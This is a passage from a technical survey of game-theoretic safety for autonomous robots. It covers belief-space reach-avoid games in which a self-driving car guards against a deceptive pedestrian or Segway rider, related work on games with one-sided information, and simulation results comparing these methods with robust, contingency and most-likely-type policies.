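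The hypothesis can hold even when the car misidentifies the type. For example, if the car mistakes a Segway rider for a pedestrian, the hypothesis still holds when the rider moves down at no more than 2 m/s. It fails if the rider accelerates to 8 m/s while the car assigns "Segway" a probability below ε.

### The belief-space Isaacs equation

With these definitions, the reach-avoid equation from earlier becomes:

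V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d in Û(z), of V(F(z, u, d)) } }

The value now depends on the belief as well as the physical state, so the same position and speed can be safe under one belief and unsafe under another. The opponent chooses from a set Û(z) that changes during play, whereas the set in the physical equation is fixed. The next state includes the updated belief, so both players can plan for what the robot will have learned. Hu and colleagues also let the adversary choose a bounded physical disturbance and a bounded error in the robot's observation of the opponent.

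The safety margin g and the target function ℓ still depend only on x, so a wrong belief matters only if it leads to a collision or keeps the car from its destination. For a filter that only has to prevent failure, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses the same equation without the target function.

Hu and colleagues' Proposition 1 guarantees that, if the inference hypothesis holds at every step, the maximising control brings the robot from any joint state with V(z) ≥ 0 to its target without entering the failure set.

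The earlier proof still applies because this is an ordinary reach-avoid game with a longer state. The next z depends only on the present z and the two actions, and the opponent's options depend only on z. If V(z) is zero or more and the robot has not yet arrived, the robot has a control that keeps V from becoming negative, whatever the opponent picks from Û(z). This remains true as the robot's belief changes, because F already includes those changes. In a simplified version with five state variables, few enough to solve on a grid, the car never failed in 1,000 simulated trials in which the hypothesis held.

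In the purely robust game, by contrast, the car guards against every type all the time. Every action in Û(z) is also in the robust game, so V(x, b) is at least the robust V(x). Adding the belief can therefore enlarge the safe set but never shrink it, though the extra states are safe only if the inference hypothesis is true.

Setting ε to zero restores the robust game exactly. Every probability is at least zero, so every type always meets the threshold and Û no longer depends on b. The belief still changes, but it has no effect on the margins, the physical motion or the opponent's options, so V takes the same value for every belief.

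### How an opponent keeps both types open

Suppose the threshold ε is 0.2 and the car starts with even odds between "pedestrian" and "Segway rider". If the person does something three times as likely for a Segway rider as for a pedestrian, the odds of "pedestrian" become one to three. That is a probability of 0.25, still above ε, so pedestrian actions stay in the bound. A second such action makes the odds one to nine, a probability of 0.10. This is below ε, so the car stops guarding against upward movement.

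An opponent can prevent this by following the first action with one that is three times more likely for a pedestrian. In the table, S stands for the Segway-like action and P for the pedestrian-like one.

| Actions so far | Probability of "pedestrian" | Types in the bound | Speeds the car guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | both | 8 m/s down to 2 m/s up |
| S | 0.25 | both | 8 m/s down to 2 m/s up |
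| S, S | 0.10 | Segway only | 8 m/s down to 0 |
| S, P | 0.50 | both | 8 m/s down to 2 m/s up |
| S, P, S | 0.25 | both | 8 m/s down to 2 m/s up |
| S, S, P | 0.25 | both | 8 m/s down to 2 m/s up |

With actions of this strength, both types stay in the bound as long as the counts of the two kinds of action never differ by more than one. The opponent can maintain this balance indefinitely, and the car then has to be as cautious as if it had learned nothing. Hu's 2026 paper plots a simulated run in which a trained adversary does this, keeping the probability of "pedestrian" close to one half.

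The likelihoods that Hu and colleagues use are bell curves around the two average velocities mentioned earlier, zero and 4 m/s down. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, a downward speed of s m/s multiplies the odds of a Segway by e^(s−2). The S action in the table is then moving down at 3.1 m/s, and the P action is moving down at 0.9 m/s.

Hiding therefore limits what the opponent can do. One step at 8 m/s multiplies the odds that it is a Segway by about 400, and it would have to stand still for three steps to make "pedestrian" plausible again. Over a longer period, the evidence for Segway and pedestrian balances only if the opponent moves down at about 2 m/s on average.

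### Why no type is ruled out for good

The last row of the table shows that the car can reconsider a type it has ignored. After two Segway-like actions, the car ignores "pedestrian", but a single slow step raises that type's probability to 0.25 and immediately restores the pedestrian's actions to the bound. The bound then allows the opponent to move up at 2 m/s.

V already accounts for this sequence. When the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.10, the robust game lets the opponent move up immediately, while a method that permanently discards unlikely types assumes that it never will. In the belief-space game, the opponent can move up only after a slow step that the car can see. If the probability has fallen to 0.01, the opponent first needs three steps at 0.9 m/s. The car may use only positions that are safe given that much warning.

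In this example, only "pedestrian" can return so easily. Once the car has set "Segway" aside, the hypothesis limits the opponent to pedestrian speeds, none of which counts as evidence for a Segway. "Segway" can then return only if the car's observations are wrong or the opponent violates the hypothesis. If the opponent accelerated to 8 m/s, the probability of "Segway" would jump from 0.10 to 0.98 in one step, but Proposition 1 does not cover that step, and the car may already be too close.

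Hu and colleagues tested such a case in a larger version of the crossing with nine possible destinations for the person. The car began with a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross and 0.01 for each other destination, which was below the threshold of 0.05. The simulated person crossed, then abruptly turned back towards a destination the car had set aside, which broke the hypothesis. The car soon corrected its belief and avoided a collision. A contingency planner, which permanently discards unlikely types, started with one destination and collided after 6.7 seconds. A robust policy stopped the car and ran out of time. This is a single hand-picked run, so it shows that recovery can work but not how often.

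### How the car makes the opponent reveal its type

The opponent gains by keeping its type ambiguous until it can use an action that the car no longer has room to escape, while the car gains by learning the type early, since that shrinks the bound. The equation includes no reward for learning, so the car seeks information only where a smaller bound later on would raise V.

Hu and colleagues relate this to *dual control*, a term from Feldbaum's 1960 work on controllers whose actions both steer a system and reveal facts about it. Here the opponent's actions are also dual, because they threaten the car and mislead it.

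In one simulated run of the 18-variable crossing, the car started with a uniform belief. For the first 4.4 seconds, as the car approached, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway actions, and both types stayed in the bound. The car then turned left, toward the "up" side. To block it, the person had to move up, which a Segway cannot do, so the car could tell that the person was a pedestrian. A pedestrian could come back down at no more than 2 m/s, so the car turned right and passed in front.

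The left turn worked because it forced the opponent to choose between staying ambiguous and chasing the car. By the calculation above, staying ambiguous means drifting down at about 2 m/s, away from the car's new path. To chase the car, the opponent would have to move up, and under the same bell curves a single step up at 2 m/s is about 55 times more likely for a pedestrian. The car could pass safely in either case.

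Both players in this run followed policies from adversarial reinforcement learning, so neither was exactly optimal. A real pedestrian who is not trying to hit the car may not respond to the left turn. The guarantee holds either way, because V covers every reply within the bound, including doing nothing.

### Earlier games with changing information

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) had already combined a person's position and the robot's belief into one state, but used it for prediction. The method finds everywhere the person could reach by taking only actions that the belief at each moment makes likely enough, and treats these actions as equally possible. In the paper's example, the robot expects the person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. The predicted region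 is smaller than the full forward reachable set and relies less on the exact probabilities than an ordinary Bayesian forecast. The robot then plans around the whole region, as in other forward reachability methods.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how long a robot needs to learn a person's goal. It models the learning rule as a dynamical system whose state is the robot's estimate and whose control input is the person's behaviour. The *worst-case time to learn* is the longest the person can keep the robot from becoming, say, 90 per cent sure of the true goal. The person may only take actions that are reasonably likely given that goal, because otherwise they could unrealistically abandon it just to confuse the robot.

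Their main example is a self-driving car turning left at a crossroads while an oncoming driver may go straight or turn. A contingency planner guards against both possibilities until a *branching time*, and after that against only one. Bajcsy and colleagues set the branching time to the worst-case time to learn. In simulations that started from even odds, the closest distance between the cars then averaged 0.55 m. With a fixed branching time of about a third of a second, it averaged −0.76 m, where a negative distance means that the cars overlapped. With the worst-case time, the car ended an average of 3.4 m from its goal, compared with 6.9 m when it guarded against both possibilities throughout. The clearance varied by about 0.8 m between runs, so the average of 0.55 m does not show that every run was safe.

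The same method finds the behaviour that delays learning longest. A person walking towards one of two places in a living room would zigzag, much like the alternating actions at the crossing. But the robot in this analysis only observes, so it cannot act to make the person reveal the goal, and after the branching time it no longer guards against the other possibility. *Deception Game* adds the robot's own moves and allows types that were ruled out to become possible again.

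Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, studied a more abrupt change in information, in which a road user is hidden at first and then comes into view. Their game has two stages. In the first, the car has to commit to a path without seeing the other vehicle, whose driver may know that path and choose the worst response for the car. Once the car sees the vehicle, both sides can react to each other and an ordinary pursuit game begins. The hidden driver wins only by reaching, while still unseen, a position from which it can win the second stage.

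This leads to a test with two regions. The *forward hidden set* contains every state the other vehicle could be in at a given time without having been seen. The *danger zone* contains every state of that vehicle that would leave the car unable to escape, even after seeing it. Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can stay safe exactly when it has a path that avoids its known obstacles and keeps the two regions from overlapping at all times.

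The simplest case is a car climbing a hill when a vehicle may be stopped beyond the crest. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop, so it may keep that speed only while it can see at least 56 m of clear road. As it climbs and sees farther, it can go faster. A planner that avoids every place a hidden vehicle could reach has to drive more slowly, because it ignores what the car will see later.

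In a simulation of a car behind a slow truck, Zhang and Fisac's planner first dropped back to see past the truck, then moved into the oncoming lane while keeping the option of returning. It finished overtaking when the road was clear enough and aborted when an oncoming vehicle appeared early. The more cautious planner stayed behind the truck. As at the crossing, the car moves to learn, but here it learns by changing its view rather than by provoking a response. The analysis treats one hidden road user as a strategic player and any others as regions to avoid entirely. It also assumes perfect sensors.

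### Replacing Bayes's rule with a neural predictor

A model with two types and a bell curve cannot describe traffic at a busy junction. Modern self-driving systems use neural networks to predict several possible paths for each vehicle from the recent scene, and assign a probability to each path. The game needs only a belief and a set of actions for each type, so it can use such a network.

Hu and colleagues used Motion Transformer, a predictor trained on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. From 1.1 seconds of history, it produces 64 possible paths over the next 8 seconds. Each path serves as a type. The program calculates the acceleration and steering needed to follow each path, and allows the opponent to deviate from these by up to 2 m/s² and 0.1 radians. It merges overlapping paths and ignores those with a probability below 0.05. The inferred control bound is the union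 of the remaining action sets.

At every training step in this version, the simulator runs the predictor on the latest history and uses the change in the predictor's output as the belief update, so f_L needs no explicit formula. The state has 200 numbers: eight for the two cars and three for each of the 64 paths (two for the predicted action and one for its probability). Hu and colleagues train the policies with *ISAACS*. If the adversary proposes an action outside the bound, they move it back inside.

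In this simulation, the adversary learned to steer the predictions by deviating slightly from the expected path. These small deviations quickly and sharply changed the forecast, which let the adversary shift the bound towards actions that would intercept the car. A standard planner that replanned from each new forecast collided in every test that included an adversary. It always used the latest prediction but did not account for the other driver changing the next one.

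Proposition 1 is weaker here, and not only because the trained networks make errors. It requires z and the two actions to determine the next z, but the predictor's next output also depends on the last 1.1 seconds of motion, which z does not contain. Two encounters can have the same z but different histories, and the predictor's next output may differ between them. Hu and colleagues tested only one junction, with a target and failure set designed by hand.

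In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) add the robot's plan to the predictor's inputs. In their simulation, a robot arm and a person reach for mugs and bottles on the same table, and neither knows which object the other wants. The person prefers a different kind of object from the robot, and switches if the robot seems to be going for the same kind. A prediction that takes the robot's plan into account can therefore be narrower. Each of the person's two controls has a possible range of 20 units, and the predicted bound covers about 8 units on average with the plan and 12.5 without it. When the person is changing their mind, the bound is only slightly narrower with the plan, at roughly 13 units compared with 14.

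In this method, the robot can shrink the opponent's options by choosing a plan that people tend to yield to, but this helps only if the person does yield. Pandya and colleagues tested the arm with a stubborn simulated person who never switched objects, and collisions stayed at about 2 per cent of trials. They explain that the predictor still gave some probability to not switching, so the bound on the opponent's actions still included it. When the simulated person always went for the object the robot seemed to want, contrary to the training data, collisions doubled to 3.8 per cent.

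### Who chooses the threshold, and how

The threshold reflects how far the designer trusts the robot's inference, and it plays the same role for the belief as the disturbance bound did for the slope of the floor. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.2 drops a type once the actions against it outnumber the actions for it by two, while a threshold of 0.05 requires a lead of three. The lower threshold gives the opponent a larger bound at every belief, so V cannot rise and the safe set cannot grow.

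The threshold also has an upper limit. With n types and a threshold above 1/n, an evenly spread belief excludes every type from the bound, so the opponent has no allowed action. For the nine destinations, that limit is about 0.11, so the 0.2 that suits two types would be too high. The crossing therefore uses different thresholds for the person's type and destination.

Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset, or having the supplier of the prediction software guarantee one. To test it, an engineer could replay recorded encounters and note, at each step, the highest probability the robot gave to any type capable of the next action. If that probability fell below 0.2 in 12 of 1,000 encounters and below 0.05 in one, those counts would show how often the hypothesis would have failed at each threshold. But people in recorded traffic are rarely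 trying to mislead a robot, so the test may underestimate how often the hypothesis would fail against an opponent who is.

Hu writes in the 2026 paper that an opponent's action may fall outside the bound because the inference lags behind what the opponent is doing, or because the designer chose the threshold or the action sets badly. In 20,000 simulated crossings with a trained adversary, the action fell outside the bound at least once in 475. Of those, 338 (71 per cent) ended in failure, compared with 100 (0.5 per cent) of the other 19,525. The inference may not have caused all 338 failures, since the adversary also steers towards positions that are dangerous anyway.

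A fixed threshold does not adjust if the robot's inference is worse than expected during operation. Pandya and colleagues propose, as future work, that the robot monitor its predictions as it runs and switch to the robust controller when they become unreliable. The robot would have to switch while still inside the robust safe set, which is smaller than the one it has been using.

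## When does it pay an opponent to hide what it knows?

The person at the crossing could mislead the car because the car updated its belief by a fixed rule. In an older approach to studying deception, game theorists let one player know a fact that the other doesn't, assume that both play as well as possible, and derive the uninformed player's belief from that play. They can then work out when the informed player should hide the fact, when it should use the fact openly, and what the secret is worth.

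### One secret, two games

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began studying such games in the 1960s. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019) restate three of their examples in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*. An icy road can illustrate them. One of two lanes is icy, with equal odds, and only the opponent knows which. In each of many rounds, the opponent and the robot pick a lane at the same moment and then see each other's choice. The robot doesn't see the score until the end. In the first example, the opponent wants as many points as possible and scores as follows:

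| Lanes chosen | Ice on the left | Ice on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 1 | 0 |
| Both right | 0 | 1 |
| Different lanes | 0 | 0 |

The opponent can hide its knowledge by choosing its lane with a coin toss. Whichever lane the robot takes, that lane is icy half the time and the opponent joins it half the time, so the opponent averages 0.25 points per round. If the opponent always took the icy lane instead, it would average 0.5 points in the first round, but the robot would then know where the ice is and stay in the other lane, so the opponent would earn nothing more. Hiding therefore earns more in a long game. If both players know which round is the last, the opponent can hide until then and take the icy lane once, when the robot can no longer react.

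In the second example, the signs are reversed, so the opponent loses a point whenever both players are in the icy lane. If it picks its lane by tossing a coin, it loses an average of 0.25 points per round. It does better to reveal what it knows by always taking the dry lane. The robot soon learns where the ice is but can't use that knowledge, so the opponent loses nothing.

For other odds, let p be the probability of ice on the left. The *non-revealing value* u(p) is what the game is worth if the opponent ignores its secret. In the first example, the opponent goes left with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average whatever the robot chooses, so u(p) = p(1 − p). With the signs reversed, u(p) = −p(1 − p).

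### Releasing part of a secret

An opponent can also release some of its information by making a random first move whose odds depend on the secret. If the robot knows those odds, its belief moves from p to one of two new values: p′ with probability q, or p″ with probability 1 − q. This is *belief splitting*. Bayes's rule requires the new beliefs to average out to the old one:

q p′ + (1 − q) p″ = p

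The opponent then earns q u(p′) + (1 − q) u(p″), which lies on the straight line between two points on the graph of u. The most it can earn from such splits is the *concave hull* of u, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that this hull is the value of the long game. When u(p) = p(1 − p), u is concave, so no split improves on hiding. When u(p) = −p(1 − p), the hull is zero everywhere, and the opponent reaches it by revealing everything.

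The third example shows that revealing the secret only some of the time can be better for the opponent than always hiding or always revealing it. When both players go left, the opponent now scores 1 if the ice is on the left and −2 if it is on the right. When both go right, it scores 2 if the ice is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. At even odds, hiding is worth 0. Revealing is worth 2/3 with ice on the left and −2/3 with ice on the right, so it also averages 0. But suppose the opponent reveals ice on the left half the time and never reveals ice on the right. Overall, it reveals the secret a quarter of the time and then earns 2/3. Otherwise, the robot's belief in ice on the left falls to one third, where u is still 0. The opponent's average score is therefore 1/6.

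The opponent needs only one such release, at the start. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend this result in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*. They prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is still the concave hull whenever no finite number of moves affects the payoff.

In a safety game the opponent minimises the payoff, so the value is instead the *convex hull* of u, the highest convex function that is nowhere above u.

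### Two accounts of the robot's belief

In these games the robot knows the opponent's strategy, including how likely each type is to make each move, but not the opponent's type or the outcome of any random draw. When the robot is 90 per cent sure of something, it is therefore wrong one time in ten. The opponent can withhold or release evidence, but it cannot shift the robot's belief in a false direction on average.

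In *Deception Game*, an opponent can benefit from hiding what it knows because the car's fixed rule can lead it to mistake a slow Segway rider for a pedestrian. In equilibrium, a car that faced riders with a reason to deceive it would expect them to ride slowly. If they rode slowly as often as pedestrians walk slowly, the car could not use slow movement to distinguish riders from pedestrians.

The equilibrium account makes stronger assumptions: the robot knows the possible types of opponent, how common they are and what each one wants, and the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. Castellon Koltun and colleagues point out that the uninformed player in their proof needs to know the opponent's strategy to calculate its belief, and that there may be no single strategy that is good against every opponent. This account suits contests between capable rivals whose possible aims are known, such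 as team sports or the defence of several targets. Most pedestrians do not play equilibrium strategies, so a belief based on one would be wrong about them.

The belief-space game suits an engineer who has already built a predictor and wants to know what an adversary could do with it. The game requires no assumption about the opponent's aims, but its guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis.

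The two accounts also differ in what is secret. At the crossing, the type determines which actions are possible, whereas in the games below every type has the same actions and only the payoffs differ.

### Choosing the moment to reveal

On a road or a playing field, the situation changes as the players move, so it matters when they reveal what they know. Cardaliaguet (2006) proved in *Differential games with asymmetric information* that games in continuous time have a value even when the players have different information about the final payoff, provided they can randomise. *A BSDE approach to stochastic differential games with incomplete information* (2011) explains that players need to randomise because they have an incentive to hide what they know, and their moves would reveal it if each piece of private information always led to the same move. The standard proof also uses Isaacs's condition,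 but Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues (2014), in *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs' condition*, do without it by taking the limit of games with ever shorter time steps.

*On a continuous time game with incomplete information* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2008) shows how an informed player who minimises a cost should time the release of its secret. It covers games in which the cost depends on time and the players' actions but not on a moving physical state. Let p be the other player's belief about the secret, and let H(t, p) be the cost per second at time t if neither player uses the secret. The value of the game is the lowest average total of H over all random paths of p that have no drift. The informed player can therefore plan the path of the other player's belief first and then choose the moves that produce it.

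In *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse a game that Hexner published in 1979. An attacker heads for one of two goals and wants to end up closer to it than a defender who doesn't know which goal it is. If the defender thinks the two goals are equally likely, an attacker who hides the goal aims midway between them, and so does the defender. The attacker's penalty for aiming at the wrong place is d₁(t) per second and the defender's is d₂(t), so the attacker's net penalty is d₁ − d₂. Once the attacker reveals the goal, both aim correctly and the net penalty is zero.

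Suppose the game lasts one second, with d₁ = 2t and d₂ = 1. Revealing the goal immediately gives a total of 0, and so does never revealing it, because the early gains and later losses cancel. Revealing it after half a second gives −0.25, the attacker's best possible result. The game starts like the icy-lane game where hiding helps the attacker and ends like the one where revealing does. Other games can have several such changes, depending on the motion, the payoffs and the constraints.

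### How the uninformed player defends itself

The uninformed player can't simply choose the best reply to its belief, because the right reply depends on a type it doesn't know. It can instead work out how much each type could earn against a given strategy, and pick a strategy that keeps all of those amounts low enough. Ghimire and colleagues illustrate this with a version of a textbook game. One opponent in three is tough and the others are weak. The opponent orders beer or quiche, and the uninformed player then decides whether to bully it. The opponent earns:

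| Order and response | Tough opponent | Weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, bullied | 2 | −2 |
| Beer, left alone | 1 | 0 |
| Quiche, bullied | 1 | −1 |
| Quiche, left alone | 0 | 2 |

In equilibrium, tough opponents always order beer, and weak ones order it a quarter of the time to pass as tough. The uninformed player initially believes the opponent is tough with probability one third, then raises this to two thirds after seeing beer or lowers it to zero after seeing quiche. It bullies everyone who orders quiche and half of those who order beer. Against this strategy, a tough opponent earns at most 1.5 and a weak one at most −1, whatever they order. These limits hold even if the uninformed player is wrong about how common each type is.

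The general method is the *dual game*, whose state replaces the belief with one target for each type. The uninformed player randomises to minimise the largest shortfall from these targets over all types.

### A football attacker who must not be caught

The main theorem of Ghimire and colleagues adds a failure set to these games. The informed player minimises a cost that becomes infinite if the state ever enters the failure set. The uninformed player tries to force that to happen and, where it can't, to make the cost as high as possible. They prove that this game still has a value and that the value is convex in the belief. In states where the informed player can avoid failure, with u for its action, v for the other player's and τ for the time step, the value approximately satisfies:

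V(t, x, p) = convex hull over p of { min over u, max over v, of V(t + τ, x′, p) }

Here V is the informed player's cost, so its sign doesn't separate safe states from unsafe ones. The minimum and maximum give the cost of one step in which the informed player reveals nothing, and the convex hull adds the benefit of splitting the belief. If the hull splits p into beliefs pʲ with probabilities λⱼ, the informed player finds the best action for each pʲ. A player of type i then chooses the action for pʲ with probability λⱼ pʲ(i)/p(i). The informed player never needs to randomize over more actions than there are types.

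The example is a simplified football match-up with eight state variables. An attacker runs for one of two goals on a field two units wide, and a defender catches the attacker by coming within 0.05 units. If catching is not allowed, the attacker's best plan is to hide which goal it has chosen until time 0.4 and then head for it, but this plan would get it caught in the game with catching. In that game, the computed attacker avoids the defender while pursuing its goal and makes some of its moves at random. In simulations from many starting positions, it tended to hide its choice when the two goals were equally far away. The defender's equilibrium strategy was more cautious than its best reply to a known attacker strategy.

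This theorem does not provide a safe policy for the car at the crossing. In the football game, the player with the secret must avoid being caught, while at the crossing the player without it must avoid a collision. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that the formulation in *Deception Game* can include such constraints, but object that it does not show how equilibrium play is structured, such as when to split a belief.

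That structure makes much larger games solvable. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* that with I types, the informed player needs at most I different actions at any moment and the uninformed player at most I + 1. They apply this to American football with 22 players and ten time steps, where the offence secretly plans either a run or a throw. With ten possible values for each component of each player's acceleration, an ordinary game tree would have about 10⁴⁴⁰ branches. The offence's tree has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A laptop solved the game in 30 minutes. The offence hid its plan for half a second, while coaches estimate about one second.

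The half-hour covers only one starting position. Computing the value for all positions and beliefs takes far longer, and Ghimire and colleagues prove a bound for this that grows exponentially with the number of time steps. In a ten-step version of Hexner's game, the attacker in their solver's solution revealed its goal at 0.60 seconds on average, while the exact answer is 0.5 seconds. The theory also assumes that the players' motion is not random. If it is, the informed player can't control the belief precisely, and the equations give only a lower bound on its cost.

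### Reducing sensitivity to the unknown

The less informed player can also act without forming a belief about the hidden information or computing an equilibrium, as *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information* (Comandur, Vechalapu and colleagues, 2024) proposes. In its example, a pursuer chases a slower evader near a moving obstacle. The pursuer can't see the obstacle and knows only its starting position and nominal velocity. The evader knows the obstacle's true velocity, so it can try to lure the pursuer into a collision with it.

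The pursuer's defence is to avoid paths on which a small error in the assumed velocity would matter. With x_p for the pursuer's position and x_w for the obstacle's assumed position, the squared distance between them changes with the assumed velocity at a rate proportional to:

t (x_p − x_w)

The factor t appears because an error in velocity causes an error in position that grows with time. The pursuer multiplies this sensitivity by a weight that is largest at the obstacle's edge and shrinks with distance, then adds the square of the result to the objective it minimises. This *desensitised* strategy keeps the pursuer farther from the obstacle.

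In the simulations against a luring evader, the obstacle moved at 0.35 units per second instead of the 0.25 the pursuer assumed. Without the penalty, the pursuer hit the obstacle. When the penalty was added and the pursuer treated both components of the obstacle's velocity as uncertain, it went around the obstacle and caught the evader. When it treated only one component as uncertain, it got stuck at a point where the penalty was lower than anywhere nearby, even though that component was the one it had wrong.

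Each result is a single run, and Comandur and colleagues describe their analysis as heuristic. The evader planned its lure for a pursuer that heads straight at it, so a better-informed evader might have beaten the desensitised pursuer. The penalty also trades safety against a quick capture, so it cannot guarantee that the pursuer will miss the obstacle. The method is useful when an engineer has a nominal model but no list of types or probabilities. An evader that detours around the true obstacle reveals where it is, but the method does not use this information, and Comandur and colleagues leave that inference to future work.

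### Random moves and guarantees for every run

The value of a game with random moves is an average. In the first icy-lane game, the robot's best strategy limits the opponent to an average of 0.25 points per round. If each point were a crash, the robot would crash in a quarter of the rounds even if it played perfectly.

A guarantee that holds on every run has to cover every move the robot might randomly choose. If all of those moves are safe, the robot could always pick the same one and be just as safe, so randomising never enlarges the safe set. Randomising can still help in an unsafe state. In the earlier swerving example, if the car picks its side by a coin toss that the person can't see, the two collide only half the time.

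In the football game, being caught carries an infinite penalty for the attacker, so even a small chance of it is unacceptable. Ghimire and colleagues therefore use deterministic strategies to find the states where the attacker can't escape. The network they use for this takes the time and the physical state as inputs, but not the belief. Secrets and random moves affect only how well the attacker does in the remaining states.

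An opponent's hidden goals make no difference to a robot that must avoid a collision on every run, because the robot has to be ready for every action the opponent can take. The opponent's capabilities matter because they determine those actions. But even a correct belief about the opponent's type shrinks the set of actions to guard against only when it rules out a type completely. If there is a one per cent chance that the opponent is a Segway, the robot must still guard against a speed of 8 m/s. The belief-space game can ignore such an unlikely type only because its inferred control bound includes a threshold.

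The equilibrium account faces a further difficulty when the payoff records only whether the robot fails. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that win-or-lose games with one-sided information need not have a value, and they construct further examples without one. Their own theorem doesn't cover safety, because a single early crash settles the outcome whatever happens later. Without a value, a cautious engineer has to assume that the robot commits to its strategy first, as in the belief-space game. In that game, the robot's belief follows a known rule, so the Isaacs equation can be solved without first finding an equilibrium between players with different information.

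## Do these games give safer or less cautious robots than worst-case reachability?

The belief-space game and worst-case reachability can describe the same car, road and failure set, differing only in what the opponent may do. Worst-case reachability lets the opponent take any action in a fixed set U, while the belief-space game limits it to the inferred control bound Û(z), which always lies inside U. In theory, this difference determines how the resulting robots compare in safety and caution, but in practice the comparison also depends on how well a program has solved each game.

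### What the smaller action set proves

The belief-space value is never below the physical one, because a robot in the belief-space game can always ignore its belief and follow the robust policy.

The equations lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a program solves both games in rounds from the same starting values. Let Vₖ(x) and Vₖ(z) be the physical and belief-space results after k rounds, and suppose that Vₖ(z) ≥ Vₖ(x) for every belief. Then for any control u:

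min over d in Û(z) of Vₖ(F(z, u, d)) ≥ min over d in Û(z) of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) ≥ min over d in U of Vₖ(f(x, u, d))

The first inequality holds because the physical value of the next state is no larger than its belief-space value. The second holds because giving the opponent more actions cannot raise the minimum. Choosing the best u and comparing the result with the margins preserve this order, so the order holds after every round and for the final values.

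The extra safe states depend on one more assumption, the inference hypothesis. Suppose the car needs 1.5 seconds to clear the point where it crosses the person's path. In that time a pedestrian covers at most 3 m and a Segway rider up to 12 m. The robust car waits for a gap of 12 m, while a car that no longer considers "Segway" will cross with a gap of 5 m. If the person is in fact a rider and speeds up to 8 m/s, they reach the car's path in about 0.6 seconds, while the car is still crossing.

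In theory, then, the robot is less cautious but no safer. While the hypothesis holds, neither policy fails if it starts in its own safe set. If the opponent takes an action outside Û(z) but inside U, only the robust policy keeps its guarantee.

### A crossing small enough to solve exactly

Hu and colleagues tested this on a reduced version of the crossing with five state variables: three for the car, one for a person who moves along a line, and one for the belief. They computed four policies on grids of the same resolution, so training errors cannot explain the differences. The *most-likely-type* policy guards only against the currently most probable type. The *contingency* policy guards against every type above the 0.2 threshold but permanently discards any type that falls below it. The *robust* policy always guards against both types, and the fourth comes from the belief-space game.

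The car drove through the same 1,000 random scenarios under each policy, with varied starting states, initial beliefs and true types of the person. In a second batch, the person could break the inference hypothesis by taking actions from types to which the car assigned a probability as low as 0.05. The times are the car's averages for reaching the 100 m mark.

| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Time |
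|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Belief-space game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis holds, the results match the theory. Neither the robust policy nor the belief-space policy failed, and the belief-space policy was 1.5 seconds faster than the robust one. It took only a quarter of a second longer than the most-likely-type policy, which failed in one run out of nine.

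When the person violated the hypothesis, the robust car still never failed, while the belief-space car failed in 33 runs and the contingency car in 37. A difference of four runs in 1,000 is too small to show that the belief-space car is safer than the contingency car, but it was clearly faster in that batch.

Whether 1.5 seconds is worth the risk depends on how often people violate the hypothesis. If each encounter with an opponent like those in the second batch carries a 3.3 per cent risk of failure, such opponents must appear in fewer than about one in 33,000 crossings to keep failures from this cause below one per million crossings.

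### The same crossing with learned policies

The full crossing has 18 state variables: seven physical ones, two for the probabilities of the types, and nine for the probabilities of the person's possible destinations. That is far too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained all the policies with adversarial reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 scenarios against each of four opponents and counted a run as a time-out if the car had not finished within 10 seconds. Each cell gives failures first, then time-outs:

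| Opponent | Most likely type | Contingency | Robust | Belief-space game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, stays inside the inferred bound | 40.7% / 0% | 31.2% / 8.3% | 22.3% / 62.3% | 5.7% / 0.2% |
| Deceptive, may leave the bound | 62.5% / 0% | 51.3% / 2.3% | 8.1% / 76.3% | 36.4% / 0% |
| Attacks without using the car's belief | 5.2% / 0% | 1.5% / 0.8% | 7.4% / 73.8% | 1.0% / 0.5% |
| Walks to a goal with some randomness | 10.3% / 0% | 6.0% / 8.5% | 5.2% / 49.3% | 0.5% / 0.2% |

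In three of the four rows, the belief-space car was both the safest and the most likely to finish. When the person was simply walking somewhere, the robust car timed out in half the runs, while the belief-space car timed out in two of 1,000.

The exception is the second row, where the opponent used the same trained policy as in the first but Hu and colleagues no longer moved its actions back inside the inferred bound. The belief-space car's failure rate rose more than sixfold, to 36.4 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for the robust car. In the third row, the opponent learned to attack with the full set of actions but without using the car's belief, and the belief-space car failed in only 1 per cent of runs, so the dangerous opponent is one that can both mislead the car and then act outside the bound.

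If both kinds of deceptive opponent appear on the road, the belief-space car fails less often overall than the robust car unless more than about 37 per cent of those opponents can leave the bound. In the exact solutions, however, the robust car is at least as safe no matter how few of them can leave the bound.

### Why a robust policy fails at all

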